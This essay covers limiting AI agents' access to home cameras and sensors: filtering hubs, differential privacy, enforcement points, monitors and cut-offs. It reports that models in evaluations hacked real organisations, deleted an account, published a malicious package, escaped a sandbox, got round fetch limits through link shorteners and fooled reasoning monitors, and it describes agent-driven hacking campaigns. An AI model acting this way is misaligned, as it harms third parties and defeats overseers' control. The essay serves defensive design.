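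Zhu and Wang tested the design on 12 kinds of action, each reachable by five routes. A separate program confirmed that all 3,464 recorded runs followed the rules. This is good evidence that the software meets its specification, but they didn't test it against attacks on a working agent. The guarantee also covers only the routes on the list. For a doorbell, the list would need to include the hub, the maker's app and website, and any direct video stream on the home network. If the owner overlooked the direct stream, the agent could still watch the front door live without a ticket.

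## Giving agents less than the raw feed

A policy can limit an agent to the front doorbell camera, but if the camera's tool returns video, the agent still receives everything in view. Reduced output avoids this by placing a trusted component between the sensor and the agent, which passes on only what the task needs, such as an event, a count, a cropped or blurred picture, or a yes or no. Because the agent never receives the raw footage, it can't leak that footage even if an attacker hijacks the agent.

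Some products already work partly this way, such as Nest cameras with their "Package seen" events. A camera that recognises parcels itself can keep the picture in the house. If the maker's cloud does the recognition, the agent receives less, but the maker still receives everything.

### A filter in the home

*Peekaboo* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes a hub that filters sensor data before it leaves the house. For each app, the developer writes a manifest that states what data the app collects, under what conditions, and where the data goes. The developer builds the manifest by linking together ready-made processing steps from the hub's set of sixteen, called operators. The hub runs these steps and blocks any data flow that no manifest declares.

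One example is a doorbell app that identifies visitors:

1. The camera sends the hub an image when something moves.
2. A "detect" operator marks any faces.
3. A "select" operator crops the image to those faces.
4. A "post" operator sends the crops to one named web address.

For the parcel task, the hub would need a parcel detector. A "retrieve" operator could then pass on the detector's result without the picture. Because there are few operators and their code is open, an owner or auditor can work out from the manifest what data leaves the house.

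Jin and colleagues collected more than 200 uses for smart-home data and wrote 68 manifests to cover them. Only three always needed raw data: a cooking device that analyses ingredients, a toilet that checks for disease and a microphone that measures lung function. They then tested three filters on existing recordings and compared them with Microsoft's cloud services.

| Filter | Data sent without filter | Data sent with filter | Result in the cloud | Result with filter |
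|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doorbell that sends only faces | 12 GB | 200 MB | F1 score 95.3% | F1 score 94.3% |
| Camera that responds only to people | 164 MB | 7 MB | F1 score 96.2% | F1 score 93.2% |
| Voice assistant that disguises the speaker | Full recording | Altered recording | 9.27% of words wrong | 11.88% of words wrong |

The F1 score combines missed detections and false alarms, and a perfect score is 100 per cent. The doorbell's 200 MB is less than 2 per cent of the original data, although the paper's summary gives the figure as 6 per cent, which is closer to the share of images sent. The voice filter slightly changed pitch and tempo, which cut speaker recognition accuracy from 100 to 27.7 per cent. Guessing among the test's six speakers would have been right about 17 per cent of the time, so the filtered audio still carried some information about who was speaking.

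Filtering added little delay, even on hardware that cost about $100. Reducing an image to the positions of a person's joints took 210 milliseconds, but it cut the time to send the data from 275 to 40 milliseconds. The voice filter added 106 milliseconds because it didn't make the recording smaller.

The doorbell result also shows why the amount of data a filter removes is a poor measure of privacy. This filter removes about 98 per cent of the data but keeps the courier's face, the part that best identifies them. That is unavoidable for an app that recognises visitors, but an agent that checks for parcels doesn't need faces.

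### Controlling where the data goes

*FlowFence* (Fernandes, Paupore and colleagues, 2016) lets an app's code use the full data but controls where the results can go. The developer puts the code that handles sensitive data into modules, which run in an isolated environment called a sandbox. The rest of the app receives only an opaque handle, a reference that it can pass to another module but can't open. The system labels each handle with the source of its data. Before anything reaches a lock, a screen or the internet, the system checks whether the policy allows data from that source to go there.

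In one test, an app unlocked a door when it recognised a face. Its policy let camera data reach the lock but not the internet, and let the door's status reach both. The app could therefore tell the owner that the door had opened, but it couldn't upload the visitor's picture. Recognising a face and unlocking the door took 882 milliseconds with the protection and 841 without it. The protection also meant more work for developers. The three apps the researchers converted grew from an average of 232 lines of code to 332.

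An agent could also use such handles to request that a parcel detector run on the latest doorbell image and that the result go to the owner's phone, without the agent seeing either. But if the agent needs the result itself, perhaps to decide whether to contact the courier, the owner has to allow camera data to reach it. FlowFence doesn't limit how much data passes along an approved route, so a filter like Peekaboo's would still have to reduce the picture to a yes or no.

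### Sending only what a rule uses

Automation services such as IFTTT connect devices and online accounts through simple rules, and they often receive more data than the rules use. For example, a rule might post the sender and subject of emails from a bank to a chat channel during office hours. The service also receives the text of those emails, as well as the emails that arrive at night.

*Practical Data Access Minimization in Trigger-Action Platforms* (Chen, Alhanahnah and colleagues, 2022) introduces minTAP, a system that withholds data that a user's rule doesn't need. When the user creates a rule, software on their device works out which items of data the rule needs and signs the list. The service supplying the data, such as an email provider, then blanks everything else before sending the data. In a more precise version, the service also runs the rule's code on each new event and sends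 nothing if the rule would take no action.

Chen and colleagues applied minTAP to 34,419 real IFTTT rules that handled sensitive data. It withheld a median of four sensitive items per rule, such as email addresses and links to private files. The basic version added 0.45 milliseconds and the more precise version added 5.5 milliseconds, delays too small to notice in a service whose rules take more than two minutes on average to run.

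*Data Privacy in Trigger-Action Systems* (2020) presents a stricter design, eTAP, in which the automation service processes encrypted data that it can't read. eTAP could run all 500 of the most popular IFTTT rules, but each rule took 55 per cent longer and the service could handle 59 per cent fewer of them at a time.

An agent has no fixed code to analyse in this way. For routine jobs, though, a household could have the agent write a rule once, such as "message me when a parcel arrives", and then disconnect the agent. The rule would keep running with minimal data, and the agent would no longer have access to the doorbell.

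### From 21.6 gigabytes to 180 bytes

Suppose the doorbell streams video at 2 megabits per second, or 21.6 gigabytes a day. If the hub instead reports to the agent once a minute whether a parcel is at the door, it sends 1,440 yes-or-no answers a day. Each answer carries at most one bit, so the total is at most 180 bytes. The video is 120 million times larger, not counting network overhead.

Now suppose the hub instead reports whether anyone is in the living room, at the same rate. The volume is still 180 bytes a day, but the reports show when the household gets up, leaves for work and goes to bed. After a month, they also show which evenings the house is usually empty.

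Reporting every minute whether a room is occupied takes very little data, because the answer doesn't change often. If it changes eight times a day, a list of the minutes when it changed contains the same information as all 1,440 answers. Recording which of the 1,440 minutes a change happened in takes 11 bits, so a day takes 88 bits and a month about 330 bytes, roughly the length of a short email.

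If a sensor sends a message only when something changes, the timing of the messages reveals people's routines, even if the messages are encrypted. Sending messages of equal size at regular intervals, whether or not anything has happened, would hide those routines from someone watching the network, but not from the agent that reads the messages.

### What simple sensors reveal about people

Sensor readings that seem harmless separately can reveal what people are doing when combined. For *PrivateHub*, Gao, Pan and colleagues (2026) placed air-quality monitors in two office rooms. The monitors measured sound level, light, temperature, humidity, carbon dioxide and fine particles, but recorded no speech or pictures. Five people each typed, made Zoom calls, wrote on a whiteboard and stood drinking. A fairly simple classifier, trained without labels for who was doing what, identified the activity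 with 82 to 87 per cent accuracy, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. With so few people and rooms, the result may not hold in a busy family home.

Wi-Fi signals can also identify people, even if they carry no device. As somebody walks through a room, their body changes how radio waves travel between the router and other equipment. Newer devices regularly broadcast unencrypted reports on the signal they receive, which the router uses to aim its transmissions. For *BFId*, Todt, Morsbach and Strufe (2025) recorded these reports while 197 volunteers walked past, and obtained usable data for 161. Their system picked the right person 99.5 per cent of the time. It could still identify people wearing a backpack or carrying a crate, although it had learned only from normal walks.

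The test conditions favoured the system. Volunteers wore no skirts, heels or baggy clothes, and the system chose among people whose walks it had already recorded, so the test doesn't show whether it would recognise that someone was a stranger. Accuracy also fell below 5 per cent when Todt and colleagues trained the system on reports from equipment in one position and tested it on reports from the other positions. That would make it hard to track a person from one building to another, but it offers less protection at home, where a router may stay on the same shelf for years and the system would have only a few residents to tell apart.

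Motion sensors reveal less. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Explainable Activity Recognition in Smart Homes* (2025) finds that they can't show precisely what somebody is doing, and that language models struggle to interpret their data. Movement near the stove suggests cooking, but movement in the living room could come from many activities. An agent that receives only motion events would therefore learn little about what people do in a room, though it could still learn when they are there.

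Processing a signal for one purpose can leave other information in it. *Differentially Private Feature Release for Wireless Sensing* (2025) warns that Wi-Fi data prepared for monitoring breathing or recognising activities may still identify the person. According to *Protecting Human Activity Signatures in Compressed IEEE 802.11 CSI Feedback* (2025), common countermeasures such as smoothing or rounding the readings offer no formal privacy guarantee and often make the Wi-Fi connection worse. A hub that passed on only "breathing normally" would be safer than one that passed on the processed signal.

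Gao and colleagues propose replacing real readings with synthetic ones. Their program runs in the home and generates data that hides private activities while keeping permitted ones recognisable. On three sets of recordings, it cut the accuracy of recognising private activities by 40 to 50 per cent, with little effect on the permitted ones, and it remained effective when the attacker retrained on the synthetic data. The test assumed that the attacker could learn nothing from timing. Synthetic readings would also be a poor choice for an agent that has to act on them, such as one that controls ventilation and needs the real carbon dioxide level.

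None of these filters helps with the Wi-Fi reports. Anyone within range can record them directly, without going through a hub that could filter them. Todt and colleagues suggest encrypting the reports, which would require a change to the Wi-Fi standard.

### Question budgets and coarser answers

If each answer reveals a little, the hub can limit how much an agent learns by limiting how many answers it gives. *Privid* (2021) applies this idea to cameras in public places. An analyst submits a question, such as how many people passed a shop, along with the software that will count them. The system cuts the video into short chunks, runs the software on each chunk separately, combines the results and gives the analyst only the total, with random noise added.

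Privid is based on differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's presence can change the answers. Adding or removing that person can change the probability of any set of possible answers by a factor of at most e^ε, where the video's owner chooses ε. A smaller ε gives more privacy but needs more noise. Each answer uses up part of a fixed budget for the frames it covers, and Privid rejects further questions about those frames once the budget is gone.

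To set the noise, Privid needs to know how many results one person could affect. The owner estimates the longest time anyone stays in view, ρ, and how many times they appear, K. If each chunk lasts c seconds and produces at most m results, then

affected results ≤ m × K × (1 + ⌈ρ/c⌉)

where the brackets mean rounding up. Suppose a courier appears once, for up to 30 seconds, and each five-second chunk produces one result. The courier could affect 1 × 1 × (1 + 6) = 7 results. With ε set to 1, a simple count would be off by an average of 7. That hardly matters for a street with 5,000 pedestrians a day, and in tests Privid was 79 to 99 per cent as accurate as a system without the protection.

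The same error makes the answer useless to an owner who wants to know whether one parcel has come. More noise-efficient software wouldn't solve this, since Privid is designed to hide whether any one visitor appeared. Privid also works poorly for residents, because a person who spends five hours an evening in the living room could affect 3,601 results, and the noise needed to hide that person's presence would obscure almost any answer about a household.

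The protection weakens when people return. Privid gives the example of a person who appears twice a day under a policy that allows for two appearances. Over a week they appear 14 times, and the limit for the question "was this person here at some point this week?" rises from e^ε to e^(7ε), or from about 2.7 to about 1,100 when ε is 1. The limit for any particular day stays at about 2.7.

A household could use a simpler budget, such as six questions a day about the doorbell and none about the living room. All agents should share one budget for each camera. Otherwise three agents would have three budgets, and someone who obtained all their answers could combine them. Privid also accounts for analysts who work together. The owner would also have to fix the questions in advance, because an agent that chose its own could distinguish about a million possibilities with twenty yes-or-no questions.

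Adding noise to answers gives little protection unless there is also a limit on how much an agent can ask. If a hub randomly decides each time whether to answer truthfully, and does so 75 per cent of the time, an agent that asks the same yes-or-no question 15 times and takes the majority answer will be right about 98 per cent of the time. The hub could prevent this by saving its first answer and repeating it. That is harder when the question is whether someone is in a room, because the true answer can change from one minute to the next. The hub has to keep generating new answers, and the agent can combine them because the true answer usually stays the same.

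Another option is to give the agent coarser times. "The parcel came this afternoon" is enough for most owners and reveals less about the courier's round than "ten past two". One answer every three hours about the living room would hide short absences but still show that the house is empty on weekdays. How well coarser timing works also depends on the sensor. When Todt and colleagues discarded many of the Wi-Fi reports from each walk, their system still identified people almost as well.

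### When the filter fails

A filter can only hide what it detects, and one missed frame can be enough to identify somebody. Privid's developers ran an advanced object detector on clips from three outdoor cameras, and it missed 5 per cent of the people and vehicles in one, 29 per cent in another and 76 per cent in a crowded street scene. Blurring based on this detector would have left most of that crowd visible.

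Cropping fails more safely than blurring. If the detector in Peekaboo's doorbell overlooks a face, the hub doesn't send it and the owner may miss a visitor, whereas if a blurring filter overlooks a face, the agent receives it unblurred. For the parcel task, the safer design therefore sends nothing unless it recognises a parcel, even though it will sometimes fail to report one.

Blurring every face in camera footage would still leave clues to people's identities, such as the distinctive bag or unusual bicycle in Privid's examples. A former partner would probably recognise someone from these, even if a stranger might not.

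Language models can help decide what to hide. In *Evaluating the Efficacy of Large Language Models for Generating Fine-Grained Visual Privacy*, Zhang, Yi and Ma (2025) asked models that interpret images to choose what to obscure in simulated home scenes, based on who was present and what they were doing. Human judges rated the best model's choices 4.00 out of 5 for appropriateness. This is encouraging for systems that must adapt to guests and family members, but such a model could still make mistakes that a guest would mind.

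The filter also has to be trustworthy, because it receives the raw data withheld from the agent. Jin and colleagues assume that nobody has compromised the hub, that its operators have no security flaws and that every device sends its data through the hub. Many home cameras don't meet the last condition, since they connect straight to the maker's cloud. Fernandes and colleagues also trust the hub's software and don't address side channels, such as the time a module takes to finish, through which an app might still leak information.

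Some questions are too open for a fixed filter. An owner who asks whether anything unusual happened at home today hasn't named an object to detect, and a count or a yes or no wouldn't be much use. A language model running in the house could summarize the footage without the video leaving home. But a summary can contain almost anything, including who visited and what they said, and text on a sign in front of the camera could influence it. Small models that run at home are also less capable than those in the cloud.

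*Towards Privacy-Preserving and Personalized Smart Homes via Tailored Small Language Models* (2025) describes HomeLLaMA, an assistant that handles what it can with a small model in the house. When it needs help from a cloud model, it removes sensitive details and hides the real command among invented ones, so the cloud provider has to guess which one the owner gave. This could work well for an occasional request, but if the owner asks the same thing every evening while the invented commands keep changing, the provider might eventually spot the one that recurs.

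## Which access controls hold as agents become more capable

Whether an access control keeps working as agents become more capable depends largely on what makes it effective. A shutter over a camera lens blocks a highly capable agent as completely as a weak one, but a factory password or an instruction not to use the living-room camera does not.

| What the control depends on | Examples | When it fails |
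|---|---|---|
| The agent's obedience | Instructions in a prompt, training to refuse harmful requests | The agent misjudges its situation, puts its task above the instruction, or follows a stranger's text |
| The difficulty of an attack | Short passwords, undocumented protocols, flaws that nobody has found yet | An attacker has enough skill, time or money |
| Human attention | Permission prompts, indicator lights, logs that somebody has to read | Nobody looks, or people approve requests out of habit |
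| An enforcement point the agent can't alter | Scope checks at the hub, policy checkers, network blocks, lens shutters | The rule is too broad, the component is faulty or switched off, or another route goes around it |

Some controls belong in two rows. A classifier that reviews tool calls can refuse them, as an enforcement point does, but it works only as long as it is hard to fool. Controls that rely on difficulty also vary widely in how hard they are to defeat. A random password of 12 letters and digits has about 3 × 10²¹ possible values, and trying them all at a thousand guesses a second would take about 100 billion years, so a more capable agent gains almost nothing by guessing faster. Barriers that consist of tedious or specialised work are much weaker. For example, an AI agent helped the DJI Romo's owner work out the vacuum's private protocol.

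### Tests that reached real companies

Some of the best evidence on obedience comes from accidents at Anthropic. The company tests its models' hacking skills with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional company's machine and find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which models were told in the prompt that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, which supplied the exercises, had left the connection open. The models broke into the systems of real organisations.

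These cases centred on company servers, databases and a public software registry, not cameras. But the models mostly got in through weak passwords and pages that required no login, which are also common weaknesses in cameras. Anthropic tried to contact the three affected organisations in July and reached two, neither of which had noticed the intrusion.

Anthropic found those three incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs, and later found a fourth that its first search had missed. The runs differed in model, task and configuration, as btw.media points out, so dividing three by 141,006 would not give a valid failure rate. According to the same article, the cases all lacked an independent system to decide whether a destination was authorised.

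The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that had almost the same name as the fictional target. It recognised that the company was real and carried on, downloading users' data and deleting an account.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems ran within about an hour. It used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. The model kept stating that it was in a simulation.
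- An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's application, then concluded that the target was real and stopped.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abandon the task. A fault in the test software prevented this, and it went on to break into a third party's machine.

In July, Anthropic judged these to be closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' training. By September it had changed its mind, and concluded in a longer assessment that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on and had been reckless in pursuit of a narrow task.

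### What an instruction can achieve

For that assessment, Anthropic reran Opus 4.7 from the moment it found the real company, sometimes with small changes to what it saw. With no changes, the model acted against the target in about 69 per cent of reruns. Adding a domain record that showed an established business left the rate almost unchanged, at 67 per cent. A banner on the company's system stating that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23 per cent, and most of the remaining cases involved only reading. A firm note in the user's message prohibiting access cut it to zero.

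A clear instruction is therefore worth giving. But the published percentages are all consistent with 48 reruns per version, and if that was the number, a result of zero could still mean a true rate of up to about 6 per cent. Mythos 5 was also less responsive than Opus 4.7. Stronger hints that it was on the real internet made it more likely to mention possible harm, but didn't meaningfully change what it did until the evidence was unambiguous.

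The wording of an instruction matters too. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". An agent can discover that the second sentence is false and then has no instruction to follow. For the same reason, telling a household agent "don't use the living-room camera" is better than telling it "the living-room camera isn't connected".

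Asking an agent about its permissions is a poor substitute for checking them. When researchers asked Opus 4.7 whether it was authorised to access the company's system, it answered yes 75 per cent of the time. When they then asked who had granted that authorisation and whether it covered a real company's working system, the model conceded every time that it did not have permission.

Newer models seem to be more obedient. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80 per cent of the time, and its successors, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so roughly 30 per cent of the time. The July report is weaker evidence of improvement. The most advanced of its three models stopped by itself, which the security company Sophos found encouraging, but that looks like luck because the model backed away only about 5.5 per cent of the time when Anthropic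 reran the exercise from the same point.

The 30 per cent rate, which would be alarming in an agent with access to a living room, doesn't transfer directly to that setting. The exercise instructed the models to hack something, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. The newer models also took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the setting was simulated. Still, the figure shows that training can substantially reduce bad behaviour and leave far too much of it to rely on obedience alone.

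### When an agent works around a limit

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less serious cases on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In some cases, Claude worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. In others, it used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. It also exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and submitted sensitive forms that it should have left alone. According to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), one form was a homicide tip to a police department, in which the model wrote that it might have information about the case.

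Anthropic says these actions had minimal real-world impact. The two workarounds are the most relevant to sensor access because they show how an agent can follow the wording of a restriction and still defeat its purpose. If a rule checks only the first address in a chain of links, an agent can reach a blocked address at the end of the chain. In a home, a rule might block the living-room camera by name but leave open a dashboard that includes its picture.

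Withholding a tool can fail in a similar way. Willison left a coding agent to work on a problem with a web page and returned to find it opening browser windows, although he hadn't asked it to use browser automation and didn't think it could. The agent had written small programs to open them. If an agent can run its own code, removing its "view camera" tool may therefore remove only the easiest way to access the camera.

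An agent is more likely to try workarounds when it can't complete its task. Anthropic now asks partners to confirm that each exercise has a solution, because agents often look for other ways to finish when the intended target is offline. Similarly, if the doorbell's battery ran out, the parcel agent might try the living-room camera or any other camera within reach. The owner can make this less likely by telling the agent that "I couldn't check" is an acceptable answer, and the hub should block access to the other cameras in any case.

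### One person and 1,200 websites

The accidents at Anthropic involved models without the filters that protect its released products, but criminals have achieved similar results with commercial tools. Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a Chinese-speaking hacker whose agents tried to break into more than 1,200 websites and succeeded at more than 100 companies, including the farm equipment maker Deere.

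Snorre Fagerland of the security company NorForge discovered the campaign because the hacker had left the software that coordinated the agents open to the internet. The hacker's instructions were fewer than 100 Chinese characters long. The agents appeared to use both DeepSeek's models and Claude Code, and a successful break-in typically took about 23 hours. Fagerland estimated the total cost at $5,000, or about $50 per successful break-in.

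At 23 hours each, 100 break-ins would take about 2,300 hours, or more than a year for one person working 40 hours a week, not counting failed attempts. The agents took about three weeks. In September, the security company Gambit had documented another campaign, in which agents breached 25 companies and stole at least 600,000 credit card records.

Reuters could not establish how much data the hacker's agents took from the 100 companies. Deere said it had no indication that anyone had accessed sensitive information, and SharkNinja, which makes home appliances, said the affected site held only product support information. The targets were mainly online shops, so the campaign does not show how many home cameras the same approach would compromise.

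Being difficult to break into now protects a system less. In one case, agents found no weakness in a large company's main application, so they searched for related systems, found a control panel and spent hours working out how to exploit a subtle flaw in it. Few human intruders would spend a day trying to break into one family's doorbell camera. But if a successful break-in by an agent costs about $50, somebody with a grudge against one household, such as a former partner, could afford it.

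### How a one per cent chance adds up

Persistence does the most damage to controls that work most of the time. If an attack has a probability *p* of getting past a filter, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of getting past a filter, an attacker has about a 10 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, 50 per cent in 69 and 63 per cent in 100. A filter that lets through one attack in a thousand only delays the attacker, who reaches 63 per cent again after 1,000 attempts, and agents make the extra attempts easy.

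The calculation assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. In practice, a filter that recognises one attack will usually recognise others like it, so a hundred minor variations are less likely to produce a success than the calculation predicts. An attacker who learns from each refusal does better than predicted, because later attempts are more likely to work than earlier ones.

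Repeating a request doesn't weaken a fixed rule at the hub, but a persistent attacker can still find another route, as the agents did with the control panel. The owner then has to find and close those routes, a job that can be finished in a home with four connected devices but takes much longer in a large company.

### Faster discovery, slower repair

Closing routes also means fixing software flaws, and AI now finds flaws much faster than people fix them. By mid-November 2026, organisations that track these flaws had recorded more than 100,000 that year, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI.

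Most of these flaws probably existed already, so a higher count doesn't mean that software has become worse. Software gets safer when a defender finds a flaw and repairs it. Attackers have continued to exploit only about 1.4 per cent of recorded flaws, but with more than 100,000 recorded, that is at least 1,400 flaws. The same share of the previous year's total would be fewer than 700.

Fixing software flaws takes longer than finding them. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that AI has found. In November, VulnCheck counted 217 entries marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, or about 22 reported flaws for every one marked fixed, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026). This ratio probably overstates the long-term backlog, because some reports may have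 been too recent to act on and some repairs may not have reached the ledger yet. Still, someone has to confirm each flaw, then write and test a fix, and many maintainers have little time.

Patching a camera involves another delay, because its maker has to put the fix into new firmware and the owner has to install it. Publishing the fix can increase the danger for owners who don't install it, since an attacker can compare the old and new firmware to see what changed. Agents are likely to make that comparison easier. The CameraSwarm intruder was still using Dahua's login flaw almost five years after the patch.

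The owner of an old camera therefore can't assume its remaining flaws are hard to find. Automatic updates help while the maker still supports the device. After that, the owner can turn off remote access and move the camera to a separate network. For an indoor camera, unplugging or replacing it may be the only sensible choice.

Defenders use the same technology, but it will help some devices more than others. Manufacturers can have models search their firmware for flaws before they sell it, and Anthropic uses its own models to look for weaknesses in the isolated environments where it runs its tests. A company that runs a cloud service can protect every customer within a day of finding a flaw, while the maker of a discontinued camera may have no engineers left to fix one. AI could well make abandoned devices more dangerous even as it makes well-supported ones safer.

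### When the enforcement point fails

Controls enforced outside the agent can be missing without anyone noticing, as the accidents at Anthropic also showed. A block on internet access would have been the right kind of control, and everybody involved believed it was in place, but it was not. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had been relying largely on "a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment.

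Capable agents can also defeat a correctly configured boundary. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw and then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An enforcement point that runs on complex software may contain such flaws too, while a lens shutter has no software to exploit. The risk with a small rule checker on its own device is probably somewhere between the two. That checker is much safer than one on a laptop where the agent can run code, because the agent might stop or edit it there.

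These failures are a reason to test enforcement points, because owners can test a rule more conclusively than a model's good intentions. Anthropic asks its partners to verify before every evaluation that the test environment is sealed, and to have the model try to get out under close supervision. A household owner could run a simpler test by hiding the living-room camera, asking the agent to fetch a picture from it, and confirming that the hub refuses. The test is worth repeating after an update or when a new device joins the hub, since either could change what the agent can reach.

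Strict limits also make agents less useful. In the Conseca test, a fixed policy that blocked every change kept an agent from finishing any of its 20 tasks. Owners who see too many refusals may also give the agent access to everything. It makes sense to be strictest where agents rarely need access. Few requests require video from a bedroom, so a permanent block there would rarely interfere, but permanently blocking the lamps would prevent everyday tasks that owners want an agent to do.

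Whether several imperfect layers work as well as one strict rule depends on whether they fail together. Suppose two filters each miss 1 per cent of attacks. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss the same attack about once in 10,000 attempts, and an attacker with 100 independent attempts has about a 1 per cent chance of getting through. If the second filter misses half of the attacks that get past the first, that chance rises to 39 per cent. If both filters always miss the same attacks, it is 63 per cent, the same as with one filter.

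Anthropic found an example of related mistakes when it tested its monitors on the incidents. Some of these monitors are models that read another model's written reasoning after a task and look for reckless behaviour. They missed the Mythos 5 case, which worried Anthropic most, because they accepted the agent's reasoning that the environment was simulated. A hub that checks only the token and the camera's name would avoid this problem because it never reads the agent's reasons. It can have other problems, such as a rule that is too broad, which a model monitoring the agent might catch. Sophos similarly recommends fixed controls wherever possible and treats a model's own guardrails as an extra layer of defence.

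### Logs, alerts and cut-off

When prevention fails, the damage depends on how long the agent keeps its access. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into a third party's system in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't discover the break-in until August. Anthropic had kept the transcript and could reconstruct what happened in detail, but it was too late to limit the harm.

People can't read such logs as fast as agents produce them. One of the Opus 4.7 runs contained more than 2,000 actions, and checking each for 15 seconds would take over eight hours. Anthropic later scanned about 481 million transcripts for similar incidents. Software picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. People can still misjudge automated flags. In separate checks of its training environments, Anthropic found that reviewers had wrongly dismissed some flags as false alarms.

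A monitor that acts during the task can limit the damage much sooner. Anthropic now runs one that looks for attempts to escape a test environment. When the monitor flags an action, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. In tests on the earlier incidents, the live monitors caught the behaviour reliably. The classifier behind Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two of the three main cases. These results are encouraging, but Anthropic knew about the incidents when it built the new monitors, so an unfamiliar kind of attack would be a harder test.

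Cutting off access after a suspicious attempt also changes the arithmetic of persistence. Suppose each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, and each failed attempt has a 10 per cent chance of triggering a cut-off that ends the attack for good. Even an attacker with unlimited patience then succeeds only about 9 per cent of the time:

0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.10) ≈ 0.09

If half of the failures triggered the cut-off, the figure would fall to 2 per cent. The benefit disappears if the attacker can start again, as they can when only one malicious email is blocked. Suspending the agent's access to cameras until the owner has looked at the log stops the next attempt.

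False alarms limit how sensitive such a monitor can be. If it wrongly stops one in a thousand harmless tool calls and an agent makes 200 calls a day, it will interrupt the agent about once every five days, and the household may turn the monitor off. A narrow trigger works better. An agent that needs only the doorbell should never request the living-room camera, so a single refused request is good grounds for an alert.

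The cut-off has to work without the agent's cooperation. Opus 4.6 tried to give up eight times, but the faulty test software kept it running. In a home, the reliable method is to revoke the agent's token at the hub. The hub should also keep its log where the agent can't edit it. Owners would benefit from testing revocation once before they need it, especially if the token would otherwise last for years.

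Speed matters more for cameras than for most other devices because revoking an agent's token doesn't recall the footage it has already copied. A doorbell that streams at 2 megabits per second sends 15 megabytes a minute, so if the owner notices the problem only after eight hours of sleep, the agent has 7.2 gigabytes. The agent can copy stored clips even faster, since it doesn't have to wait for the events to happen, and it might take two months of history before anyone wakes up. The hub can slow this down by capping how many clips an agent may fetch in an hour. A cap of five would limit the agent to 40 clips in eight hours.

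AI companies can also cut off customers who misuse their models. Anthropic (2026) reports that over six months it identified and disrupted a series of cyber operations in which attackers used Claude. This limits what an attacker can do with one company's service, but no provider can shut out somebody who runs a downloaded model on their own computer. The household then depends on its devices, its hub and the makers' servers to refuse that intruder's requests.
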